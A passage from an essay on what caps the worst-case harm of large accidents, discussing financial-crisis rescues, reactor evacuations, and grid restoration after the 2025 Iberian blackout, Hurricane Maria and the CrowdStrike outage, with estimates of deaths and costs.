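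Physical limits therefore support only part of Premise 2. They rule out a reactor that explodes like a bomb and a grid cascade that crosses every ocean, and they make it hard to see how a single reactor could kill more than a small fraction of one percent of humanity. They do not explain why world output fell by no more than 15% in the Depression, or why Fukushima displaced 150,000 people instead of millions. Premise 3 is also weaker than it sounds when applied to physical limits, because although the laws of physics will hold, the maximum damage they allow has already risen with every larger reactor, fuller storage pool and newly connected grid.

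## How governments and central banks limit the damage

Luck or human intervention, rather than any physical limit, stopped world output from falling further in 1933 and in 2009. An institutional limit is a person or body with the authority, money and time to stop losses from spreading. A rescuer who lacks any of these will fail. In September 2008 the US Treasury could borrow almost as much as it liked, but it had no clear power to buy shares in troubled banks. Iceland's central bank could lend to its banks, but they needed euros and it could print only krónur.

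### Limits on harm and limits on who pays

Some laws cap what one party pays without reducing the total harm. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the law requires only that Congress consider what to do. An accident as costly as Fukushima would cost about ten times that limit, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

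Japan set no cap on nuclear operators' liability, but that made little difference. Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, had insurance or equivalent cover of 120 billion yen per site, about half a percent of the government's later estimate of the cost of the accident. The government set up a public fund to keep Tepco solvent and took a majority of its shares in 2012.

A liability cap could increase harm, because an operator has less reason to spend money preventing losses it won't have to pay for. The effect is probably modest for reactors, since in a major accident the operator also loses the plant and perhaps the whole business.

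When a government pays a failed bank's creditors, it shifts an existing loss to taxpayers. If the payment also stops other banks from selling assets in a panic, it prevents new losses, and only this second effect can lower the upper bound on harm.

### How mortgage losses became a run

American mortgage losses came to several hundred billion dollars, yet US shares lost about $8 trillion in value in the year to October 2008. In *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*, Brunnermeier (2009) traces how the mortgage losses led to so much damage.

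Banks had pooled mortgages into securities and placed many of these securities in separate companies. The companies paid for them by borrowing for an average of 90 days, mainly from money market funds, which take savers' cash and promise to return every dollar on demand. The bank behind each company had promised to lend it the money if it could not renew its loans. Investment banks borrowed for even shorter periods through overnight "repos", in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back the next day. They roughly doubled the share of their assets funded this way between 2000 and 2007. Their lenders were like the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but had no deposit insurance.

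Defaults on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit, began to rise noticeably in February 2007. By July lenders could not tell which securities contained the bad loans, and many refused to renew their lending against any of these securities. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their assets. Banks then became reluctant to lend even to each other.

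Borrowers who lost funding had to sell, and Brunnermeier gives an example of how this feeds on itself. An investor buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of capital and $90 million of borrowed money, so the assets are ten times the capital. The assets fall to $95 million, which halves the capital to $5 million. To get back to a ratio of ten, the investor must cut the holding to $50 million by selling $45 million of assets. For a ratio L,

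forced sales = (L − 1) × fall in value

These sales push prices down further, which forces other investors to sell too.

Lenders make the spiral worse by demanding more capital as prices fall. If they require the investor's own money to cover 20% of the holding instead of 10%, $5 million supports only $25 million of assets, and forced sales rise to $70 million. If they refuse to lend at all, the investor has to sell $90 million.

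The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar. If half the investors had withdrawn a full dollar per share, the other half would have been left with 94 cents. Investors therefore rushed to withdraw from other funds as well, and the funds cut back on commercial paper, the short-term debt that many ordinary companies use to pay wages and suppliers. FCIC's *Crisis and Panic* quotes Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, who recalled that "the biggest corporations in America thought they were finished".

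The panic also spread to assets unrelated to housing. In Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*, Bernanke describes heavy selling of corporate bonds and of securities backed by student loans and credit cards. Households and firms with good credit then had to pay more to borrow, or could not borrow at all.

### How each intervention worked

As lender of last resort, a central bank lends against assets that nobody wants to buy, so that a bank that loses its funding does not have to sell them. Weinberg describes how the Fed widened this role in *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*. In December 2007 it began to auction loans, because banks feared that using its ordinary lending facility would make them look weak. These loans peaked at $493 billion. In March 2008 it started lending to investment banks, and that October it set up a company to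 buy commercial paper directly.

Government guarantees remove investors' reason to run. On 19 September 2008 the Treasury promised that investors in money market funds would get a full dollar per share. The run slowed only after this promise, according to *Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck* (Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues, 2013). The guarantee covered $3.2 trillion at its peak, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), but less was at risk because the funds held much of their money in government debt. The Treasury paid out nothing and earned $1.2 billion in fees.

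New capital stops the spiral of forced sales. If Brunnermeier's investor had received $4.5 million in new capital after prices fell, it could have kept all $95 million of assets. A loan would not have had this effect, because it adds as much debt as cash. On 14 October 2008 the US Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion into banks in exchange for shares. The following spring, regulators tested whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession and made the weak ones raise more capital.

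The Fed extended the rescue to foreign banks through swap lines with their central banks. Many European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American securities, and their central banks could not create dollars. In a swap, a foreign central bank sells its currency to the Fed for dollars and agrees to buy it back later at the same exchange rate. It then lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if they default.

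The table shows how long the main decisions took, using dates from the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*.

| Decision | Date in 2008 | Days after Lehman's bankruptcy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to AIG | 16 September | 1 | $85 billion |
| Guarantee of money market funds | 19 September | 4 | $3.2 trillion at peak |
| Law authorising the Treasury's rescue fund | 3 October | 18 | $700 billion |
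| Facility to buy commercial paper | 7 October | 22 | $350 billion at peak |
| Swap lines without a ceiling | 13 October | 28 | $586 billion at peak |
| Capital for banks | 14 October | 29 | $250 billion |

The two fastest decisions relied on laws from the 1930s. The Fed could lend to AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against defaults throughout the financial system, because a 1932 law let it lend to borrowers other than banks. The guarantee for money market funds drew on a Treasury fund created in 1934. Capital injections needed a new law. The Treasury secretary called for a rescue plan on 19 September, and the House of Representatives voted it down ten days later. Share prices fell about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised plan on 3 October. The commercial paper facility did not start buying until 27 October, six weeks after Lehman failed.

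Regulators also tried to slow the selling. On 19 September 2008, they banned short-selling, or betting on a fall in price, for 799 financial stocks. Such bans and trading halts can give authorities time to respond, but they do not replace lost funding.

### Whether the rescue capped the harm

In *The Financial Crisis* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2015), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimated what would have happened without the rescue. They used Moody's model of the US economy, a large set of equations fitted to past data. They removed all the emergency measures, including the fiscal stimulus, but kept ordinary interest-rate cuts and automatic spending, such as existing unemployment benefits.

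In this scenario, US output falls by almost 14%, compared with about 4% in reality. It shrinks for more than three years, and unemployment peaks at just under 16% instead of 10%. By 2014, total output is $9.7 trillion lower than it actually was, a loss of about 65% of a year's output. Atkinson and colleagues put the actual cost of the crisis at 40% to 90% of a year's output, so on these figures it would have been roughly twice as costly without the rescue.

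More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the measures reinforcing each other. In the model, output falls 6.5% if only the financial measures are removed, and almost 6% if only the stimulus is removed. These falls are about 2.4 and 1.8 percentage points worse than the actual one, but removing all the measures makes the fall about 10 points worse. The other 6 points or so come from interactions, such as fear in markets raising interest rates when banks are weak and demand is falling. These interactions are plausible, but there have been few crises from which to measure them.

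The model may also be unable to produce the worst outcomes. Even in the scenario with no emergency measures, output starts growing again in 2012 and rises by 6.9% in 2014. In models of this kind, the economy usually returns to its normal path, so they can show that a rescue made a recession shallower, but not that it prevented a collapse with no recovery.

Policymakers did much less in the 1930s. The Fed let thousands of banks fail, and in October 1931 it raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to protect the dollar's link to gold. The money supply shrank by about a third between 1929 and 1933, and US output fell nearly twice as far as in Blinder and Zandi's scenario. One likely reason is that their scenario keeps unemployment benefits and ordinary deposit insurance, which most Americans lacked in 1930. Those permanent protections may have limited the 2008 crisis as much as the emergency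 measures did.

A comparison within Mississippi is more convincing than one between decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta oversaw the southern half of the state and lent freely to banks in a panic, while the St. Louis Fed oversaw the northern half and did not. Gary Richardson and William Troost (2009) found that after a large regional financial firm collapsed in November 1930, fewer banks failed in the southern half and business there held up better. The two halves had similar economies and the same state laws, so the difference is good evidence that emergency lending works, though it doesn't show how well such lending works when a whole country is in trouble.

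Evidence from across countries is weaker. In *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019) compared up to 29 countries. They tested whether those that intervened more in 2008 and 2009 had smaller output losses in 2015–17, after controlling for their losses in 2011–13. Capital injections and guarantees were associated with smaller losses, but only at the 10% significance level. Central-bank lending and fiscal stimulus showed no significant benefit. The countries in the worst trouble tended to spend the most, which could hide a real benefit. But the study tested eight measures, so even if none had any effect, nearly one would be expected to appear significant at the 10% level by chance.

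Even after governments and central banks intervened, about 85% of the 24 countries that had banking crises in 2007–08 were still producing less a decade later than their pre-crisis trends implied.

### Critics of the rescue

Some critics say that Blinder and Zandi's argument is circular. Their model's equations are built so that public spending and bank capital raise output, so it could have produced much the same estimates before the rescue happened. Blinder and Zandi concede this and point to studies that compare American states. James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote (2011), for example, found that stimulus money, except for education grants, created jobs at about the rate such models predict. This is a fair reply about the stimulus, but comparing states cannot test the financial rescue, because the Federal Reserve's policies covered the whole country.

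A critique from the Manhattan Institute accepts that if the government had not backed the financial system, the economy might have shrunk for four years, as it did from 1929 to 1933. But it argues that if this backstop prevented a depression, little of the benefit can be credited to the stimulus. Both sides think the backstop helped, and they disagree about how much the stimulus added.

At least 29 funds, including the Reserve Primary Fund, had losses large enough to push their shares below a dollar, and one lost nearly 10%, according to Cipriani and colleagues. Savers did not find out about the other 28 because the firms that managed them covered the losses. Peter Wallison, a critic of the bailouts, doubts that the Reserve Primary Fund did much damage, since its investors lost only one or two percent, but that figure leaves out the losses at the other funds. He may be right that much of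 the withdrawal was a general move to safer assets, but companies that relied on commercial paper lost their funding either way.

Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of the Financial Crisis*, offers evidence that the panic contributed more to the recession than the fall in house prices did. He used daily financial data to measure the panic separately from the damage to household and bank finances. The panic measures predicted the steep fall in output and employment, while the measures of household and bank finances did not. Bernanke ran the Fed during the crisis, so he has a stake in the answer. He also acknowledges that the method may miss slow effects, such as families paying down debt. The finding concerns the cause of the recession and does not show that government action ended the panic, since panics can end without help. But stress in bank funding peaked after Lehman's failure and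 eased by the end of 2008, as the emergency programmes took effect, so they probably helped.

Moral hazard is a more serious objection for anyone interested in the worst case. It arises when people take more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank can make a bet that gains $10 million nine times in ten and loses $100 million otherwise. On average the bet loses $1 million, so a bank that bears the whole loss would turn it down. If the government pays any loss above $50 million, the bank gains $4 million on average and takes the bet.

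Creditors may have learned to expect rescues in March 2008, when the Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns and Bear's lenders lost nothing. Lehman's creditors had reason to expect a rescue six months later, and the shock was greater because none came. Rescues can therefore make small crises rarer while letting risks build up for a larger one, much as joining power grids prevents small blackouts but allows bigger ones.

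Blinder and Zandi tested for moral hazard using the price of insurance against default by very large banks. This insurance cost an average of about 0.2% of the insured debt a year in 2004–07 and more than 0.6% around 2015. The rise is only weak evidence that investors had come to expect less government help, because investors before 2007 also underestimated how risky the banks were. Since then governments have widened their protection. In March 2023 US authorities covered every depositor at two failed banks, including those with far more than the insured $250,000.

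Luck also played a part, though nobody can measure how much. The Fed's chairman in 2008 was an academic expert on the Great Depression. The House reversed its vote within four days. Frightened investors around the world bought US government bonds, so the Treasury could borrow more cheaply just when it needed the most money.

### What bounds the backstop

A backstop can cost very little if people believe in it. Blinder and Zandi list about $10.9 trillion of American commitments in 2008 and 2009, excluding the fiscal stimulus, and put their final cost at $156 billion. Most of the promises cost nothing because nobody had to call on them. But if investors doubt that a government can pay, they withdraw their money anyway, and the government then has to honor its promises.

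Whether it can pay depends on how large its banks are:

cost ÷ output = (bank liabilities ÷ output) × share lost

If a country's banks owe as much as the country produces in a year and lose 5% of that amount, covering the loss costs 5% of a year's output. If they owe ten times as much and lose the same share, covering the loss costs 50%.

By 2008, Iceland's three large banks had grown to about ten times the country's annual output, and they owed most of their debts in foreign currencies. On 24 September that year, the Fed opened swap lines with Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Australia. Iceland asked for one but did not get it. All three banks failed between 7 and 9 October. The government protected deposits in Iceland and left foreign creditors with most of the losses. The króna lost about half its value, and output fell by roughly a tenth over two years.

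On 30 September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed about €440 billion of bank debts and deposits, more than twice the country's annual output. Ministers thought the banks were only short of cash, but losses on property loans had made some insolvent. The rescue cost about €64 billion, or 15% of the guaranteed sum. Public debt rose from about 25% of annual output to more than 100%, and in late 2010 Ireland needed loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The guarantee had turned a banking crisis into a government debt crisis, and Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern elsewhere in the euro area.

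Neither country collapsed. Iceland comes closest to a test of what happens when a backstop fails, and its loss of output was smaller than the loss in Blinder and Zandi's scenario for the United States. But Iceland had foreign creditors to absorb losses, healthy trading partners to buy its fish and aluminium, and an IMF loan. A very large economy in the same position would weaken the countries that might have helped it.

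The United States is unlikely to fail the way Iceland did, because it owes dollars and can create them. The dollar is also the main reserve currency, which other countries hold as savings and use for trade. In a panic people want more dollars, so the Fed can supply trillions without causing much inflation. If people were instead fleeing the dollar, creating more would speed up its fall in value, and refusing to create more would let banks fail.

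If the US government could not contain a crisis, no outside body could take over. The IMF can lend roughly $1 trillion, while the US government owes more than $38 trillion. Other central banks could buy dollars to support the exchange rate, but they already hold large amounts and would suffer heavy losses if the attempt failed.

Britain, which issues a smaller reserve currency, faced a mild version of this problem in September 2022. Unfunded tax cuts alarmed investors, the price of government bonds fell sharply, and pension funds had to sell them in a spiral like the one Brunnermeier describes. The Bank of England bought £19 billion of bonds in just over two weeks, although inflation was about 10% and it was trying to reduce its holdings. The government then abandoned most of the tax cuts, and its ability to change its own policy was the ultimate backstop.

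US federal debt held by the public has risen from about 35% of GDP in 2007 to about 100%. Congress has also narrowed the emergency powers that officials used in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed's emergency lending to be open to a range of firms, so the Fed could not repeat its loan to AIG. Blinder and Zandi call the new restrictions a mistake, but the restrictions are one of the few direct remedies for moral hazard.

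Officials have become faster, however. In March 2020 the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero within two weeks, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War*. Cutting them that low had previously taken from September 2007 to December 2008. The Fed also reopened several of the facilities it had designed in 2008. Institutions are therefore part of Premise 2's explanation for why past financial accidents were survivable. Premise 3 is less secure because institutions' ability to limit the damage from the next accident depends on public debt, legal powers and trust, all of which can change within a few years.

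### Warning time and trust in a reactor accident

Governments can also limit the harm from a reactor accident by evacuating people. After the explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet officials had the authority to order an evacuation and more than a thousand buses to carry it out, but they took about 36 hours to start moving the 49,000 residents of Pripyat, the nearest town. They were also slow to warn people about contaminated milk. Poland's government had less information but acted sooner. It began giving out iodine on 29 April, three days after the explosion, and reached more than 10 million children.

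Japan ordered people within ten kilometres of Fukushima to leave about ten hours before the first reactor building exploded. Moving people so quickly prevented high radiation doses but caused many of the deaths from the evacuation. Some families fled north-west into the path of the radioactive plume because officials had not published a computer forecast of where it might go.

Command inside the plant also mattered. On 12 March 2011 Tepco's headquarters told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor while it waited for the prime minister's approval. Yoshida pretended to comply but told the workers to keep pumping. Cooling continued only because Yoshida, who had the best information but lacked the authority to act on it, ignored the order.

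Even a timely order may fail if people don't trust it. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. The governor then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered about 3,400 people, but roughly 144,000 left. They came to little harm because the containment held, but in a faster accident their cars could have blocked the roads for the families closest to the reactor.

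## How repair limits the damage

After a cascade or a panic stops, people keep suffering harm until somebody restores the service or they find a substitute. Physical limits mostly cap how many people an accident reaches, while repair determines how long the harm lasts.

### How harm adds up over time

If everyone loses service at the same moment, the total harm is

H = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) h(t) dt

Here N(t) is the number of people still without service after t hours, h(t) is the harm each of them suffers per hour at that point, and T is the time when the last of them regains service. Person-hours are the special case in which h is always 1.

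In a blackout, h usually starts low because people have temporary substitutes. Phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours, and hospitals keep a few days' fuel for their generators. Water flows until the tanks above a town run dry. People with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week, so they are in danger within days. Insulin spoils after about a month without refrigeration.

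Suppose one blackout cuts off a country of 50 million people for 12 hours, and another cuts off a region of 3 million for 100 days. The national blackout comes to 600 million person-hours and the regional one to 7.2 billion, 12 times as many. If we assume, only for illustration, that each hour after the first day does five times as much harm as an hour on the first day, the regional blackout is about 60 times as harmful.

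The last people to get power back can account for most of the harm. If three-quarters of the region got power back after a week and the last quarter waited the full 100 days, that quarter would account for 83% of the person-hours without power.

Repair therefore puts an upper bound on the harm only if there is a limit to how long it can take. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly power can be restored when the equipment survives.

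### How high voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 about 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

A power line can raise or lower the voltage around it. As Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains, a line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current I:

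net reactive power = aV² − bI²

The constants a and b depend on the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, which lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line raises it.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting about ten lines. But each line then carried less current, so the voltage rose. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes the same trade-off between damping swings and limiting voltage.

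Spain had several ways to bring the voltage down, but none worked well enough. Its solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they could not respond to the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the operator had requested and faced no penalty. Staff had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and only 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.

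At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts near Badajoz followed 19 seconds later, and then 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. The voltage therefore rose further and more plants disconnected, some at voltages they should have withstood. Automatic equipment cut off demand, the standard remedy for a shortage of generation, but this raised the voltage again. By 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese grids had both collapsed.

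Some early accounts named a lack of inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, as a possible cause. Within weeks, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that solar and wind power had left Spain with little inertia. The panel later tested this explanation in simulations. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

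### How operators restart a dead grid

A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. If the whole grid is dead, operators have to perform a black start:

1. They start a plant that needs no outside electricity. At a hydroelectric dam, for example, a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates, and the water then turns the turbine.
2. They connect the plant to a nearby line and a small group of customers. Too much demand can drag the frequency down until the plant disconnects, while a nearly empty line can push the voltage too high.
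3. They use this small live area, called an island, to send power to larger stations so that those can start too.
4. They match the frequency, voltage and timing of neighbouring islands and then join them.
5. They reconnect the remaining customers in stages as more power stations start.

If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can also extend its supply inwards, one line at a time. Spain and Portugal used both methods. A line from France was live again by 12:44 and the link to Morocco by 13:04, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Linnert and colleagues report that Morocco supplied 900 megawatts and France up to 2,000. Hydroelectric plants started islands inside Spain, and eight were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest.

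Portugal relied on a gas plant in the north and a hydroelectric plant in the south to restart its grid. The first of these black-start plants did not start until 16:11, and a line from Spain provided further support at 18:36. At 23:00, about half of Spain's demand was still unmet. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, after nearly 16 hours.

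Restoration could easily have taken longer. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists failed restarts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, where operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start plants were hard to start, and solar plants that operators could not control upset the balance between supply and demand in the isolated sections of the grid being restarted. Voice communications failed at generators and local distribution companies, but the national grid operators' systems kept working. Spain's nuclear plants could not help with the restart and needed emergency generators for cooling.

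Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, still considered the recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks, which is about eight hours longer than Spain's restoration took.

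Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called the connection with France crucial to the recovery. If all of continental Europe had collapsed, Spain could not have drawn on France, and the failed restarts would have mattered much more. An accident that reaches more people can therefore also take longer to repair. Multiplying the largest number of people an accident could reach by the longest repair time so far could underestimate the worst case, because no one has had to restart a grid on that scale without help.

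The 2025 Iberian blackout caused few direct deaths. Officials attributed eight to it, four of them from fires or fumes after people turned to other sources of light, heat or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared actual deaths with a forecast based on earlier years. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% credible interval of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, but its interval included zero.

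Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Spain over the full week. One possible reason is that some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

### Why Puerto Rico's recovery was slow and deadly

Operators in Spain and Portugal had to restart a largely undamaged grid, but crews in Puerto Rico had to rebuild theirs. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Hurricane Maria's winds were strongest along the ridges, where many power lines and phone towers stood. American utilities normally send crews by road to help each other after a storm. In Puerto Rico, people, poles and wire had to come by sea or air, and the local utility was bankrupt.

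Other services failed along with the grid. After a month only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and dialysis clinics ran short of generator fuel and clean water. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* describes homes where people could not run medical equipment or refrigerate medicine. The Weather Network's *Hurricane Maria killed thousands* reports NIST's finding that only about a tenth of the nearly 3,000 deaths happened during the storm.

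Hurricane Maria's estimated death toll in Puerto Rico depends on how one estimates the number of people who would have died anyway. The first official count, 64, relied on death certificates, but Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for recording deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted all deaths over about six months and subtracted the number of deaths in the same months a year earlier. A team at George Washington University modelled the expected deaths and allowed for people who had left the island. Kishore and Marqués, in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, reported a Harvard-led survey of deaths in 3,299 randomly chosen households and applied the resulting death rate to the whole population.

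| Estimate | Extra deaths | Period covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 | First months | Misses most indirect deaths |
| Cowan and colleagues | 1,650 | September to March | Ignores the fall in population |
| George Washington University | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | September to February | Depends on estimates of how many people left |
| Kishore and Marqués | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | September to December | Few deaths in the sample |

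Much of the gap between the estimates of 1,650 and 2,975 deaths comes from emigration. Cowan and colleagues also calculated death rates, which rose from 501 to 568 per 100,000 people. In the smaller population after the storm, that increase amounts to about 2,180 extra deaths. The survey's higher figure is consistent with the others because its interval is so wide. A toll of 2,000 to 3,500 fits the evidence best.

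These deaths can be used to check roughly whether harm per hour rises as a blackout goes on. Puerto Rico lost nearly 8 billion person-hours of power, so 2,975 deaths is about 0.37 per million person-hours. In Spain, about 45 million people lost power for around 10 hours, so 167 deaths is the same rate. These rates alone suggest that an hour without power is no more deadly in a long blackout than in a short one. But the interval for Spain runs from about 0.06 to 0.67, and some of the deaths there may have come only days early.

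The timing of the Puerto Rican deaths is evidence against this. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (2020) gives totals of 1,271 by the end of October and 2,098 by the end of December, which match the George Washington series. About 830 people therefore died in November and December and about 880 in January and February, although far fewer were without power by then, so deaths per person without power seem to have risen. But some of the later deaths could have resulted from treatment that people missed in the autumn.

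### Computers that need repair by hand, and land that nobody can repair

Software repairs can be almost instant if the broken computers can still receive them. In July 2024 CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. They crashed again each time they started, so most could not download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Many had encrypted disks, which also required a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were running again ten days after the accident.

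If each repair took 15 minutes, the whole job took about 2.1 million hours of work, or 21 hours each for 100,000 technicians. Repair takes longer as an accident grows if the number of repairers stays the same. A fault that disabled a hundred times as many computers would need 2,100 hours from each of those technicians, about a working year. Most owners would wait much less than that because many could follow instructions and repair their own machines. Microsoft has also since added a feature that lets some computers download a repair when Windows cannot start.

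No one has restored the Chernobyl exclusion zone. About 40% of the caesium-137 that fell there in 1986 has not decayed, and plutonium in the soil will last for thousands of years. Crews could remove contaminated topsoil, as they did in parts of Fukushima, but doing so across such a large area of forest and marsh would cost far more than the land is worth.

Permanent damage to land does not mean that harm accumulates forever at the same rate. Evacuees found other homes, and the Soviet government built a new town, Slavutych, for the plant's workers. The plant's other reactors supplied electricity until 2000. If the harm to each evacuee halves every five years, the total over all future time equals only about seven years at the initial rate:

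∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/5) dt = 5/ln 2 ≈ 7.2

Adaptation can limit harm when repair is impossible, much as economies grew again after 2008 without returning to their old trends. But Soviet evacuees could adapt because the rest of the country still had housing, jobs and food.

### What could turn days into months

Utilities can lend each other poles, wire and crews after a storm. Large transformers are much harder to replace, because they can weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers build most of them to order. Before the pandemic, buyers usually waited 7 to 14 months, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years in the United States.

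The main cause is rising demand. American demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, partly because of data centres. Manufacturers are expanding, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecast nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new factory capacity in 2026, led by the United States.

These figures overstate how long an emergency replacement would take, because much of the wait is time in a queue, and governments could move damaged grids to the front. Suppose American utilities receive 750 large transformers a year and a geomagnetic storm destroys 300. If every new unit replaced a destroyed one, replacing all 300 would take about five months. It could take longer because many of the new units would not fit, and a storm that damaged grids in several countries would leave them competing for transformers. Utilities could also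 use spares and move transformers from less important sites.

A grid that has lost some of its transformers can often still supply part of its demand. Former US congressman Roscoe Bartlett told TheBlaze (2016) that losing 100 to 200 large transformers would keep the grid down for a year or more. That might be true for customers who depend on those transformers. Elsewhere, operators could reroute power and ration it, for instance by giving each district a few hours a day, enough to keep water pumps running and phones charged.

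Repair can also stall because crews need phones to coordinate and fuel for their trucks, and phone masts and filling stations need electricity. In Texas in 2021, utilities cut power to some natural gas facilities, which then supplied less gas to power stations. Such loops do little harm if power returns before batteries and fuel tanks run out, but after that each delay slows the next repair.

These loops have slowed recoveries but have not stopped one so far. Crews can use satellite phones and bring in diesel from places that still have power. Puerto Rico was short of fuel, water and phone service at the same time, and crews still rebuilt its grid, though it took most of a year. Its supplies came from the American mainland, which was unaffected. If a whole continent lost power, no nearby region could send supplies in the same way.

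### Would a year without power kill most of the population?

The most extreme claim about blackouts is that a year-long blackout across the United States would kill up to 90% of the population. Peter Pry, who had served on the staff of the EMP Commission, attributed this estimate to the commission in 2015 testimony reproduced by the blog Energy Skeptic. Congress had created the commission to study nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that can damage electronics and power grids. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the share of people who would die, two-thirds and 90%.

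The 90% figure goes back to a House of Representatives hearing on 10 July 2008. Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel in which 90% of Americans are dead after a year without power. William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied that this was in the correct range. He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy.

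The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, which defends the commission and quotes from the hearing, calls the claim that the warning came from the novel a "preposterous falsehood." Commission members had their own reasons for the warning. Lowell Wood, for example, argued that Americans would be left with 1880s technology, which could not feed today's population. But the commission never published a calculation that produces 90%. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, roughly 15% of today's population, so if that were the most the country could support, about 85% would die.

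The argument assumes that nobody restores even part of the grid for a year, that little help arrives from abroad, and that people cannot keep food, water and fuel moving by other means. Pry also assumed that emergency generators at nuclear plants would run out of fuel after seven days and that their reactors would then melt down, which would require that nobody deliver diesel to these few dozen well-known sites in that week.

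An EMP attack does not count as an accident, but Pry applied the same death toll to a geomagnetic storm. In a separate statement to Congress, he acknowledged that such a storm would not directly damage cars or personal computers, but argued that a long blackout would stop them anyway once they ran out of petrol and battery power. Rationing fuel and restoring some electricity in the first weeks are therefore especially important.

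Critics mainly dispute that the blackout would last so long. Yousaf Butt argued in The Space Review that an EMP's fast initial pulse would damage equipment only within a limited region, and that grids beyond it could restart after a short outage. He accepted that a slower, weaker pulse posed a separate threat to long power lines. Several defenders of the commission published a rebuttal, also in The Space Review. The dispute is about how much equipment would fail, so it does not settle how many people would die if the power stayed off for a year.

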